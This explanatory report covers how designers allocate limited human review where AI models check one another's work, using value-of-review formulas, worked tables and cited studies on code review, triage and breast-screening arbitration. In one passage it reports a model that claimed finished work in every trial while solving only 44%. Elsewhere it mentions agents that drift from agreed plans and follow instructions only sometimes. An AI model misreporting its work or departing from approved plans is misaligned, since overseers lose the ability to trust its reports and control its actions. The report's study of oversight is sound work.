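# Allocating Human Review in Systems Where AI Models Check One Another

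## Systems in which models check one another, and the people who review them

Organisations that use AI models in bulk often have other models check the work before anyone relies on it. One model, the generator, writes a piece of software, a reply to a customer or a summary of a medical record. Another, a checker, accepts, rejects or scores the result. Many papers call a checker a "judge" or "verifier". People then look at some of what comes through. They can read only a fraction of the output, so the system's designer has to decide how to allocate their reviews.

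Volume is the main reason for having models check one another, and some of the clearest figures come from software. The newest are in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), a news agency's account of a securities filing by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the multiple at 8 for the second quarter, counting the code that a typical engineer merged into the shared codebase each day, so part of the jump may come from a different way of counting. The company also called the 8 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Reviewers' workload still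 depends on quantity, because they have to read the bad lines too.

People do not read 45 times faster than they did in 2024. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, and explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If writing and reviewing a change each took half the total time, and writing became ten times faster, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times faster (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10)).

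*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's customers, many proposed changes are skimmed under that pressure instead of read closely. In Anthropic's own codebase, only 16% of proposed changes used to get substantive comments. The company then had a team of AI agents (models that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) read nearly every change, though a person still decides whether to approve it. The share with substantive comments rose to 54%. That figure presumably includes the agents' own comments, so it is better evidence that more of the code is being reviewed than that people are reviewing more of it.

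Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that large organisations were short of review capacity before coding agents began to propose changes. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, describe the same bottleneck beyond software, wherever a person must sign off on what a model drafts, as with legal documents, financial reports and medical summaries. Some of the work that needs review consists of actions, which a reviewer may have to catch before they take effect. International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic proposes, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to publish how well it oversees what such agents do.

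Hiring more reviewers would ease all of this, but it would not remove another reason for using models as checkers. Even with unlimited time, a reviewer may fail to see what is wrong with a proof or program that is beyond their understanding. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that supervision gets harder as a system's abilities exceed the supervisor's, especially at machine scale and speed. Their approach to very capable systems therefore relies on AI for part of the oversight.

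### Common arrangements of checkers

The simplest design has a generator and one checker. In the version Lin and Zhang model, the checker returns rejected outputs to the generator for another attempt and forwards the rest to a person, who gives final approval. A false rejection sends a correct output back for needless rework. A false acceptance lets a wrong output through, which in this design mostly wastes effort, because a person still has to read it. Where accepted outputs go straight to users, false acceptances do real damage. Lin and Zhang also find that a checker can slow the whole system. When the generators are already at full capacity, rework from false rejections crowds out new work, so more checking means fewer finished tasks.

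A panel is several checkers that examine the same output and a rule for combining their verdicts. The rule matters as much as the models because it determines how readily the panel rejects outputs. If one rejection is enough to stop an output, the panel stops more wrong outputs but also more correct ones. If every checker must reject it, the panel stops fewer of both. Adding checkers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

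A cascade arranges checkers in order of cost. A cheap model checks every case and passes those where its confidence is low to a more expensive model, and the last stage may be a person. This saves a great deal of money when most cases are easy. Its weakness is that later stages never receive a case that an early stage gets wrong with high confidence. Anthropic's code reviewer isn't a true cascade, but it also spends less on easy cases. Large or complex changes get more agents and a deeper read, while trivial ones get a light pass. The average review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25, so there is a reason to ration model review as well as human review.

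A critic explains what is wrong with an output, while other checkers may return only a verdict or a number. The same code reviewer works this way. Its agents look for bugs in parallel, test the candidates to remove false alarms, rank the remaining bugs by severity and attach comments to the proposed change. Anthropic reports that it caught a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer said they would not have caught it alone. This is a vendor's anecdote about its own product, but it illustrates the appeal of a critic, which can point out faults that are hard to find but easy to confirm.

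In a debate, one model defends an answer and another attacks it before a judge, who may be a person or a third model. Over several rounds, each debater can point out flaws in the other's case. Debate is meant to help a judge who could not have solved the problem tell which argument is sounder. Practical systems combine these designs, for instance by running a panel as the second stage of a cascade or by showing a critic's comments to the final human reviewer.

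### Terms for describing the system

Escalation means sending a case from the models to a human reviewer. The review budget is the number of cases reviewers can handle, or the number of hours they can work, in a given period. Counting cases is simpler, but it works badly when cases differ in size. In Anthropic's use, the automated reviewer raises an average of 7.5 issues for changes of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 for changes of under 50. A person can therefore have fifteen times as many issues to settle in a large change as in a small one.

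Checking whether a checker or a reviewer is right requires ground truth, which is a verdict on each output that is reliable enough to measure other verdicts against. It may come from a test that runs the program, a question with a known answer, or experts who take as long as they need. A model's own report is a poor substitute. Jarmak cites an evaluation in which one model submitted finished work in every trial but, according to an external check, had solved the task in only 44% of them. Companies often do without an external check because it is expensive. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, as judged by another instance of Claude.

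The choice of ground truth also determines which errors can be measured. Engineers at Anthropic mark less than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect, which is a low rate of false alarms. That figure doesn't count the bugs the reviewer missed, and a checker whose findings are nearly always correct can still miss many. To estimate how many bugs the reviewer would catch, the company looked at those behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. These bugs had already slipped past the existing safeguards, so they were probably harder to catch than average.

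Many checkers attach a confidence to each verdict. How useful that number is depends partly on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. A checker that reports 90% confidence in each of 200 verdicts is well calibrated if about 180 are right, and overconfident if only 150 are.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks wrong outputs above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of wrong outputs caught against the share of right outputs flagged by mistake as the threshold for flagging moves. There is an easier way to think of it. Pick one wrong output and one right output at random; AUROC is the probability that the wrong one has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting as half:

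AUROC = P(score of wrong > score of right) + ½ · P(scores equal)

Suppose a checker gives suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong answers, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three right ones. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

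If all five scores are halved, AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order has not changed, but any calibration the scores had is lost. Conversely, if one answer in ten is wrong, a checker that gives every answer a 10% chance of error is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it doesn't help in choosing which answers to read. A designer who wants to send reviewers the most suspicious cases, up to the limit of the budget, needs good discrimination, while one who wants to release everything with less than a 1% chance of error needs good calibration at that threshold.

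Over-reliance means that a human reviewer accepts a model's verdict when it is wrong. It is easy to overlook because a reviewer who endorses every verdict has an excellent record of agreement but adds nothing to the models' accuracy. Tired reviewers may fall into this habit. Agreement can look the same whether or not the reviewer checked the case, so distinguishing the two requires comparing the verdicts with ground truth.

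### A running example

Consider a generator that produces answers to questions, and two checkers that each examine every answer.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Answers per day | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers among them | 500 |
| Share of wrong answers that each checker misses | 20% |
| Share of right answers that each checker rejects | 5% |
| Answers that human reviewers can examine per day | 500 |

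The generator redoes any answer that both checkers reject. Any answer that both accept goes to users, including unflagged errors, which are wrong outputs that every checker accepted. The rules don't specify what happens when one checker accepts an answer and the other rejects it. Those cases are natural candidates for arbitration, in which a human settles a case where two earlier verdicts differ, but the designer doesn't have to use the whole review budget on them.

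The budget is exactly large enough to review every wrong answer, but only if someone knew which answers were wrong. In a working system, nobody would know even the total of 500 without separately establishing ground truth. The table also doesn't show whether the two checkers miss the same wrong answers or different ones, which matters a great deal.

### Three decisions for the designer

One decision is where in the process people review. They can approve every output at the end, as in Lin and Zhang's model, resolve disagreements between checkers, or inspect answers that have already gone out. In the running example, people cannot approve every answer because there are only 500 reviews for 10,000 answers. Where people review also affects what they can still change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where an action can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where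 a rejection stops the action.

Once the position is set, the designer must choose which cases people review. The 500 reviews could go to answers on which the checkers disagree, to answers with the lowest confidence, or to those that would do the most harm if wrong. Some could go to an audit sample of cases that the designer picks at random, regardless of what the checkers said. Each choice leaves some other group of answers without human review.

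The system's designers also have to decide whether to show reviewers the answer alone, the answer with the checkers' verdicts, or a critic's full case against it. A verdict or critique can direct a reviewer to a fault they would have missed, but it can also lead them to make a mistake.

Keeping these decisions separate makes it easier to find the cause when something goes wrong. If the reviewers in the example correct very few errors, they may be poor reviewers. The selection rule may also have sent them almost nothing but right answers, the display may have put a confident wrong verdict beside each hard case, or they may have caught the errors but had no power to stop the release. More training would help only if the reviewers were poor at reviewing.

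## What a human review is worth

To choose which cases people review, a designer needs to know how much good each review would do. This depends partly on the chance that the AI's answer is wrong. It also depends on the reviewers, who cannot fix every error they see and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Researchers had already built models that hand some cases to people. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argued for treating the choice of those cases, which it called triage, as a separate problem from answering them. Researchers who compared an algorithm's average accuracy with that of human experts were implicitly deciding whether to automate every case or none. Raghu and colleagues wanted the algorithm to answer each case and also estimate how its error on that case compares with that of the person it would replace.

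They tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Doctors got about 5.5% of the images wrong and the algorithm about 4%, but the best split between the two lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images but did far worse than its average on a small set, which doctors could take over. With fewer images to cover, more doctors could also look at each one.

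The results depended on how the researchers picked images for doctors to review. Picking the images on which the algorithm was least certain beat full automation. Picking by the predicted difference between the doctors' error and the algorithm's did better, and picking by the true difference, which can't be known without ground truth, did much better still.

### The value of one review

Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being wrong, and a wrong answer does harm L if it goes out. Without a review, the expected harm is p · L. A reviewer who sees the answer corrects it with probability f if it is wrong, and overturns it with probability o if it is right. Overturning a right answer does harm M, and the review itself costs k. With a review, the expected loss is

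p · (1 − f) · L + (1 − p) · o · M + k

Subtracting this from p · L gives the value of the review:

V = p · f · L − (1 − p) · o · M − k

V is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error minus the chance that the reviewer spoils a right answer, each weighted by the stakes, minus the cost of the review. A reviewer who replaces a wrong answer with another wrong one has not corrected the error, so f is usually lower than the rate at which reviewers notice errors.

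Two cases can have equal stakes but differ in how well reviewers can check them. Case A might be a step in a specialised proof that reviewers can barely follow, and Case B a figure that they can check against a table. This comparison leaves out the cost of the review.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong (p) | 50% | 15% |
| Share of such errors that reviewers fix (f) | 10% | 80% |
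| Share of right answers that reviewers overturn (o) | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that a review corrects an error | 5% | 12% |
| Chance that a review spoils a right answer | 10% | 1.7% |
| Effect on the chance of a right answer | −5 points | +10.3 points |

Case B is the better one to review, even though case A is far more doubtful. If the designer in the running example used all 500 daily reviews on cases like A, users would receive about 25 more wrong answers a day. If the reviews went to cases like B, users would receive about 50 fewer. When stakes are equal and reviews are free, a review is worthwhile only if p is greater than o / (f + o). This threshold is 67% for case A's reviewers and about 2.4% for case B's.

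The result can reverse if one kind of error does more harm than the other. If changing a right answer to a wrong one did ten times as much harm as leaving a wrong answer in place, a review of case B would lose 5 points as well (12 − 17).

A simpler version of the rule appears in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads figures from financial documents. It combines both kinds of reviewer mistake into one number, r, the chance that a field is still wrong after review. If a review costs k and an error costs L, a review is worth its cost only when the chance that the field is already right is below 1 − r − k/L. Suppose a review costs $1 and leaves 2% of fields wrong. If an error costs $100, every field with less than a 97% chance of being right is worth reviewing. If an error costs only $5, the cut-off drops to 78%,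 so no single confidence threshold can suit every field.

The designer still has to measure r on the right kind of case. For case A, r is 55%, which is worse than the 50% chance of error before the review.

Sorting cases by doubt alone makes sense if reviewers are always right, because f is then 1, o is 0, and V reduces to p · L − k. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes such reviewers to isolate the effects of the threshold, the scores and the review budget, and describes the extension to imperfect reviewers as straightforward. The algebra is easy, but the extension can change which cases are worth reviewing, as case A illustrates.

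Some evidence from models reviewing models suggests that a reviewer can catch many errors without reliably improving accuracy. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers caught errors at the highest rate of any arrangement tested, but accuracy did not improve significantly. The model also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right. It needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, while a reviewer from a different model family needed 2.3 and improved accuracy significantly.

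The self-reviewer did little damage, but only because the model revising the answers usually kept the right answer after a wrongful rejection. It did so in 15 of 18 cases and switched to a wrong answer in the other three. The numbers are small and the reviewers were not people, but o evidently depends on what happens after a rejection as well as on the reviewer's judgement. In the running example, a person who sends a rejected answer back to the generator may do less damage than one who writes the replacement.

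With a fixed number of reviews, the designer should rank cases by V and review the highest first. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved a general form of this rule for when people can take only a limited share of cases. The best policy sends a case to a person when the model's expected loss on it exceeds the person's by more than a threshold. A tighter limit raises the threshold, which never falls below zero. In the running example, if only 300 cases had a positive V, the other 200 reviews would be better left unused for accuracy alone. V leaves out what the designer can learn about the system from a review.

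The proof assumes both expected losses are known. In practice, the designer has to estimate f and o from past cases that have both a human answer and ground truth. Okati and colleagues face the same difficulty with new cases, so they train another model on past cases to imitate the ideal policy.

### Opportunity and override risk

V applies to a single case. For a stream of cases, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) define two quantities in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Opportunity is the share of cases in which the model is wrong and the human is right. Risk is the share in which the model is right and the human is wrong. This report calls the second quantity override risk, to distinguish it from the risk that an answer is wrong. If people reviewed every case, opportunity would be the average of p · f and override risk would be the average of (1 − p) · o.

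Suppose a model and a reviewer both answer 1,000 questions:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 600 | 150 |
| Model wrong | 80 | 170 |

The model gets 750 right and the human 680. Opportunity is 8% and override risk is 15%. A perfect router, which always picks the right answer when either of them has it, would get 830 right, 80 more than the model and 150 more than the human. Because the model is the better single source, the router's gain is 80 questions, or 8 percentage points.

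A perfect router's gain over the better source, human or model, is the smaller of opportunity and override risk. The human's accuracy equals the model's plus opportunity minus override risk, so the router beats the model by the opportunity and the human by the override risk. The better source is the model when opportunity is smaller and the human when override risk is smaller.

If reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one, override risk is zero, and even a perfect router adds no accuracy over having people answer everything. In the running example, people can see only 5% of the answers, so the useful comparison is with the models alone. The most that reviews can add there is the opportunity or 5 percentage points, whichever is smaller.

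Accuracy figures for the model and the reviewer do not determine opportunity, because it also depends on whether they fail on the same cases. Shi and colleagues write it as

opportunity = P(human right) · P(model wrong) − C

where C is the covariance of their errors, a measure of how much more often they fail together than chance would predict. If errors in the table were independent, opportunity would be 0.68 × 0.25, or 17%. It is 8% because C is 9 points. If the reviewer copies every verdict, opportunity is zero.

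*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a paper on choosing among several models, gives the same result for larger groups, where a perfect router's gain over the best model is the share of cases in which that model fails and at least one other succeeds. The paper also stresses that perfect routing requires knowing in advance which answers are right. A real router gains only the opportunity cases it sends to people, minus the override cases it sends with them. If it sends the human 200 of the 1,000 questions, including 50 that only the human gets right and 40 that only the model gets right, the gain is one percentage point out of a possible eight.

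*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's confidence did not identify the cases that only people got right. A similar problem arises in choosing among several model outputs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a checker that picked the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The checker's scores correlated moderately with reference ratings (0.47), but its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had better responses overall, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

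### Errors that reviewers can fix

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, turn the idea into a score for ranking a queue:

review value = risk × correctability × impact / cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, and impact is the harm it would do. Correctability, or "intervention affordance", is high when the evidence contains the right answer and the mistake has one clear fix. The numerator corresponds to p · f · L. The score has no term for override risk, so it suits reviewers who rarely change right answers to wrong ones. It also divides by cost, whereas V subtracts it, because the goal with a fixed number of review hours is to get the most value per hour.

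If every review takes equally long, taking the cases that rank highest by this score gives the best possible selection. When reviews differ in length, choosing them becomes a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of indivisible items that fits in a limited space, and ranking by score doesn't always give the best selection. Suppose reviewers have 10 hours. One case takes 6 hours and is worth 7 points, and two others each take 5 hours and are worth 5 points. The 6-hour case ranks first, but reviewing it leaves too little time for either of the others, so the total is 7 points. Reviewing the two 5-hour cases instead would give 10.

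Sorting falls short of the best selection by less than the value of the first case that doesn't fit the budget, so the loss matters less when each review is small next to the budget. A team doing 500 short reviews a day can safely use the sorted list, but one that can review only three large software changes a week should compare combinations.

Park and colleagues tested the score on 720 answers, built from 60 facts in a set of financial questions and 60 in a set of scientific claims. Half of the answers were right, and the other half contained planted errors of five kinds, from altered numbers to claims that went beyond the evidence. The review budget was 20%, or 144 answers. One queue ranked answers by risk alone. The other ranked them by the same risk score multiplied by the correctability and impact that the researchers had assigned to the guessed type of error.

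| Ranking, at a 20% budget | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | .800 | .911 |
| Risk alone | .605 | .881 |
| Review value | .600 | .716 |
| Best possible | .600 | .600 |

With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 60% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed, so both queues found about as many as they could. But only about 43 of the errors the risk queue found were repairable, compared with about 102 for the review-value queue. The review-value queue kept its advantage at review budgets from 5% to 40%, and when as few as 5% of answers were wrong. The advantage also appeared in a 200-answer pilot where a language model supplied the risk scores. Multiplying those scores by correctability cut the share of wrong answers left after repair from .750 to .640.

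These figures depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. No human reviewers took part. The researchers assigned each type of error a correctability score by hand, then used fixed rules, also closely tied to error type, to decide whether a reviewed error counted as repaired. Altered numbers always counted as repaired, and claims that went beyond their evidence never did. When the researchers raised both components of every correctability score by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (.888 against .881 for risk alone). The researchers work at a company, Tynapse in Seoul. The errors were planted, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often real errors are correctable.

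How the two queues compare also depends on the outcome measured. Weighted by severity, the review-value queue left more harm unreviewed than the risk queue (.668 against .549), because some of the most serious errors had low correctability. A reviewer who cannot correct an answer may still be able to withhold it, but the benchmark gives no credit for that. If withholding is acceptable, the relevant column is the one for unreviewed errors, where the two queues are almost equal. The case for ranking by correctability is therefore strongest where users need an answer and reviewers have to supply a correct one.

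### Reviewing part of a case

A designer can also have people judge only parts of a case. For example, a person might assess a scientific paper's novelty and leave its clarity to a model. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) works out which parts people should judge. A model scores every part, people score a few, and a statistical predictor combines the scores to estimate the overall human verdict. The aim is to minimise that estimate's average squared error.

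Under a linear model, the value of asking a person about one part is its residual uncertainty multiplied by its predictive relevance. Residual uncertainty is the variance in the human score that the model's scores don't predict. Predictive relevance is how strongly that unpredicted remainder bears on the overall verdict, measured as the square of its regression coefficient. Suppose the human score for novelty has a residual variance of 0.04 and a coefficient of 3, while clarity has a residual variance of 0.09 and a coefficient of 1. Asking about novelty is worth 3² × 0.04 = 0.36, four times as much as asking about clarity (0.09), even though people's views on clarity are harder to predict.

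A large gap between a model's scores and people's is not in itself a reason to ask for a human review. If a model always scores clarity two points too high, the predictor can subtract two points. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for decisions on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Its overall scores were off by about 1.87 points on a ten-point scale, but a predictor trained on its scores for separate aspects was off by only about 0.70.

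The main experiment covered 3,408 ICLR papers from 2019 and 2021 and divided the assessment of each paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of the evidence. A linear predictor that used human judgements on three aspects and GPT-5-mini's scores on all ten missed the average reviewer score by 0.475 points. With human judgements on all ten aspects and no model scores, the error was 0.481. Results with two other models were within 0.013 points of their own ten-aspect benchmarks. Choosing the aspects on which the model and people seemed most likely to disagree gave clearly worse results. So did ranking aspects by the regression coefficient alone, which was often worse than choosing at random.

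The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: evidence, originality and significance. A venue could have fixed this list in advance and done as well, so the experiment supports prioritizing some aspects over others more than it supports choosing them separately for each paper.

The reported accuracy is also probably too high. The researchers used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, rather than asking reviewers about single aspects, and then predicted the scores attached to those same reviews. When they used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, two aspects recovered 86% to 94% of the available improvement, compared with 92% to 96% before. Asking about three aspects out of ten also wouldn't save 70% of a reviewer's time, since the reviewer still has to read the paper.

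The rule never chose ethics and societal impact at the budgets tested. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so the human score hardly varied and the formula gave it almost no value. Because a rare problem can still be serious, Tan and colleagues recommend that the venue decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge, rather than leave those to the rule. Always having a person judge ethics added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

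## Where in the process to put reviewers

How useful a review is depends partly on when the reviewer sees the case. A reviewer who sees the plan before work starts can redirect the whole job but has no output to inspect. Once the work is finished, the reviewer can inspect the output but may only be able to accept it or send it back. Reviewers can be placed at five main points in the process.

| Position | What the person receives | What they can change | Errors that get past |
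|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | A description of the task, perhaps with past failures | How the checkers judge every later case | Any kind of error that the criteria leave out |
| Approving actions | One proposed action, or a plan | Whether it goes ahead | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
| Arbitrating disagreements | A case with two conflicting verdicts | The final verdict on that case | Errors that every checker accepts |
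| Reviewing what the checkers pass | Accepted outputs | Whether they go out | Errors that the reviewer also misses or has no time to read |
| Reviewing what the checkers reject | Rejected outputs | Whether the rejection stands | Every wrong output that the checkers accepted |

### Writing the criteria

People who write the criteria don't have to review individual cases. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, calls this position "Human-on-the-Bridge". An expert describes the field, decides which qualities matter most and sets the scoring rules. The expert also shapes the "juror personas", which set the point of view each checker model judges from. Models then put an agent through difficult conversations, score the transcripts, vote again where they disagree and write a report. Bousetouane, who works at the company behind the software, designed the software for testing agents before release,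 so it doesn't put a person between a released agent and its users.

This position is appealing because one decision affects every later case. In the running example, each checker misses 100 wrong answers a day. If 30 of those had a common cause that a new criterion could describe, a reviewer who spent an afternoon writing it might help the checkers catch 30 more errors every day. Spending the same afternoon reading answers would help only that day's users. But a badly written criterion also affects every later case. Someone also has to find out what the checkers are missing before writing a criterion for it, which means reading real cases, including a random sample of those that no model flagged.

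Software developers do something similar when they write standing instructions for coding agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. All 17 saw a need to constrain agents in advance. Some maintained detailed instruction files or lists of things the agent must never delete, while others relied on the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked, and one said it followed instructions only some of the time. Blocking a command in software is therefore safer than instructing the agent not to run it.

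### Approving actions before they run

A person who must approve an agent's actions in advance can stop it from deleting a database, as long as the agent can't bypass the approval. A review afterward would come too late. But Bousetouane argues that agents' failures develop over a sequence of messages and actions, so someone who approves one step at a time may never see anything alarming. Constant requests can also tire people into approving without looking.

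Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never read an agent's reasoning as it ran, and the others only skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. The developers tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Stepping in midway was unreliable, and one developer found that it only worked to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

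The developers put more effort into agreeing on a plan with the agent before it began. Approving a plan lets a reviewer cover many actions with one decision, while changes are still easy to make. But an agent can depart from its plan, and several developers treated the plan as a faithful account of the work when they reviewed the finished code, which would make a departure harder to notice.

### What is left for people after the checkers have run

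After the checkers have run, their verdicts divide the cases into groups. Suppose the two checkers in the running example make mistakes independently of each other.

| Verdicts | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 8,574 | 20 | 0.2% |
| They disagree | 902 | 160 | 15% |
| Both reject | 24 | 320 | 93% |

If people used their 500 daily reviews on a random sample of the answers that both checkers accepted, they would see about one wrong answer, compared with about 75 if they reviewed 500 disagreements. Nearly all the answers that both checkers reject are wrong, but the generator redoes those anyway, so reviewers could at most save 24 right answers from needless rework. Reviewing rejections would matter more if they were final. For example, if the checkers decided which insurance claims to refuse, 24 customers would have valid claims refused.

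Arbitration works better when the checkers make independent mistakes. If they made identical mistakes, they would never disagree, so the arbitrator would have nothing to settle and 100 wrong answers a day would reach users.

### A checker in front of the reviewers

In some workplaces a person has to approve everything, so all human review is of what the checkers pass. Lin and Zhang work out when a checker placed between the generators and the reviewers saves human effort in such a system. Let α be the share of drafts that are wrong, a the share of right drafts that the checker rejects, and b the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. The share of drafts that reach a person is

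pass = (1 − α) · (1 − a) + α · b

and the share of those drafts that are right is

quality = (1 − α) · (1 − a) / pass

The checker improves what people receive only if it accepts right drafts more often than wrong ones, or equivalently, if quality is higher than 1 − α. In one of Lin and Zhang's examples, 30% of drafts are wrong, and the checker rejects 10% of right drafts and accepts 20% of wrong ones.

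| | No checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that people read, per 100 produced | 100 | 69 |
| Drafts that people approve, per 100 produced | 70 | 63 |
| Human readings per finished task | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| Drafts needed per finished task | 1.43 | 1.59 |

The checker saves reviewers' time but uses more of the generators' time, so whether it is worth using depends on which is scarcer. If the example's rates are hourly and more work is always waiting, the generators can produce 100 drafts an hour, the checkers can examine 90 and each reviewer can read 10. With only three reviewers, every draft should go through the checker, because they can then finish 27 tasks an hour instead of 21. This remains the best policy up to about six reviewers, when the checkers reach their limit. A seventh reviewer should take drafts straight from the generators.

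Beyond that point, the generators have no spare capacity for rework. With eight reviewers, only about 65 of the 100 drafts should go through the checker, even though it could examine 90. With ten reviewers, people can read every draft, and the checker only slows the system down.

A checker also saves reviewers little work when the generator is usually right. One checker in the running example passes 9,125 of the 10,000 daily answers, so people who had to approve every passed answer would have only 9% less to read. At 500 reviews a day, they would need about 18 days to review the answers passed in one day.

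How strict a checker should be also depends on whether human reviewers or generators are scarce. Lin and Zhang compare two types of task, each with 30% of drafts wrong. The strict checker on one type rejects 15% of right drafts and accepts 10% of wrong ones, while the lenient checker on the other rejects 5% of right drafts and accepts 40% of wrong ones. About 95% of the drafts that pass the strict check are right, compared with 85% for the lenient one. But 28% of the drafts the strict checker rejects are right, compared with 16% for the lenient one. If there isn't enough checking capacity for both types, the strictly checked tasks should get it when reviewers are scarce, and the leniently checked tasks should get it when generators are scarce. In between, it is best to divide the capacity. A team that hires more reviewers may therefore have to shift checking capacity from the strictly checked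 tasks to the leniently checked ones.

Fixed policies did badly in Lin and Zhang's simulations. When every draft went through the checker, the checker became a bottleneck once reviewers were plentiful. When none did, scarce reviewers spent their time on bad drafts. Even with the best division, queues grew unless the system also limited how many new tasks it started, to leave room for rework.

In the model, human reviewers never make mistakes, so no wrong draft goes out and only speed matters. If reviewers are fallible, a checker can be worth having even where it slows the work. For example, if people caught 80% of the wrong drafts they read, six of every 100 drafts would go out wrong without a checker, compared with about one with the checker in the example. That benefit would shrink if seeing mostly correct drafts made reviewers less alert.

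In the basic model, a redone draft is also as likely to be wrong as the first. This understates the chance of error if the generator keeps failing at the same hard tasks, and overstates it if reviewers' comments help the generator. An extension of the model allows for helpful comments. Rereading also takes time. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues they had to review the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts of it.

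### Arbitration in breast screening

The most detailed measurements of arbitration come from breast screening, where one of the two checkers is a human. In the UK's national programme, two people separately read each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Some centres send only disagreements to arbitration. Others arbitrate every case that either reader wants to recall, even if both agree. If a recall is treated as a rejection, these centres combine arbitration with a review of all rejections.

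*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI replaces the second reader. The researchers analysed past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and used 39 months of follow-up to establish who had developed cancer. Google made the AI system and employs some of the researchers.

The first reader's decision came from the original records, but 22 readers, working in pairs, carried out new arbitrations. Each pair looked at the current images and any from the previous screening, then at the first reader's notes and the areas the AI had marked. The two had to agree on whether to recall the woman and mark the areas that concerned them. For comparison, the same group arbitrated cases from the original arrangement with two human readers. In 93% of all 8,732 arbitrations, the woman did not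 have cancer.

With AI as the second reader, human screening readings fell by 50%, from 91,204 to 45,602. The reduction is 46% after accounting for women whose images the AI could not process, who would still need two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. They rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, at the centre that arbitrates every recall, where that policy already produced nearly three times as many arbitrations as at the other centre before AI was introduced.

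To estimate the time saved, Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. They report savings of 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Those percentages match the net saving divided by the time for screening readings alone. As a share of the whole original workload, including arbitrations, the saving is about a third at each centre.

Arbitration changed accuracy substantially. In the table below, a woman counts as recalled before arbitration if either reader recalled her. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer who were recalled, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were not recalled.

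| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, cancers that surfaced between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

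These are the cancers that the original readers found, so at least one reader must have recalled each woman. The 100% therefore does not mean that their reading was perfect.

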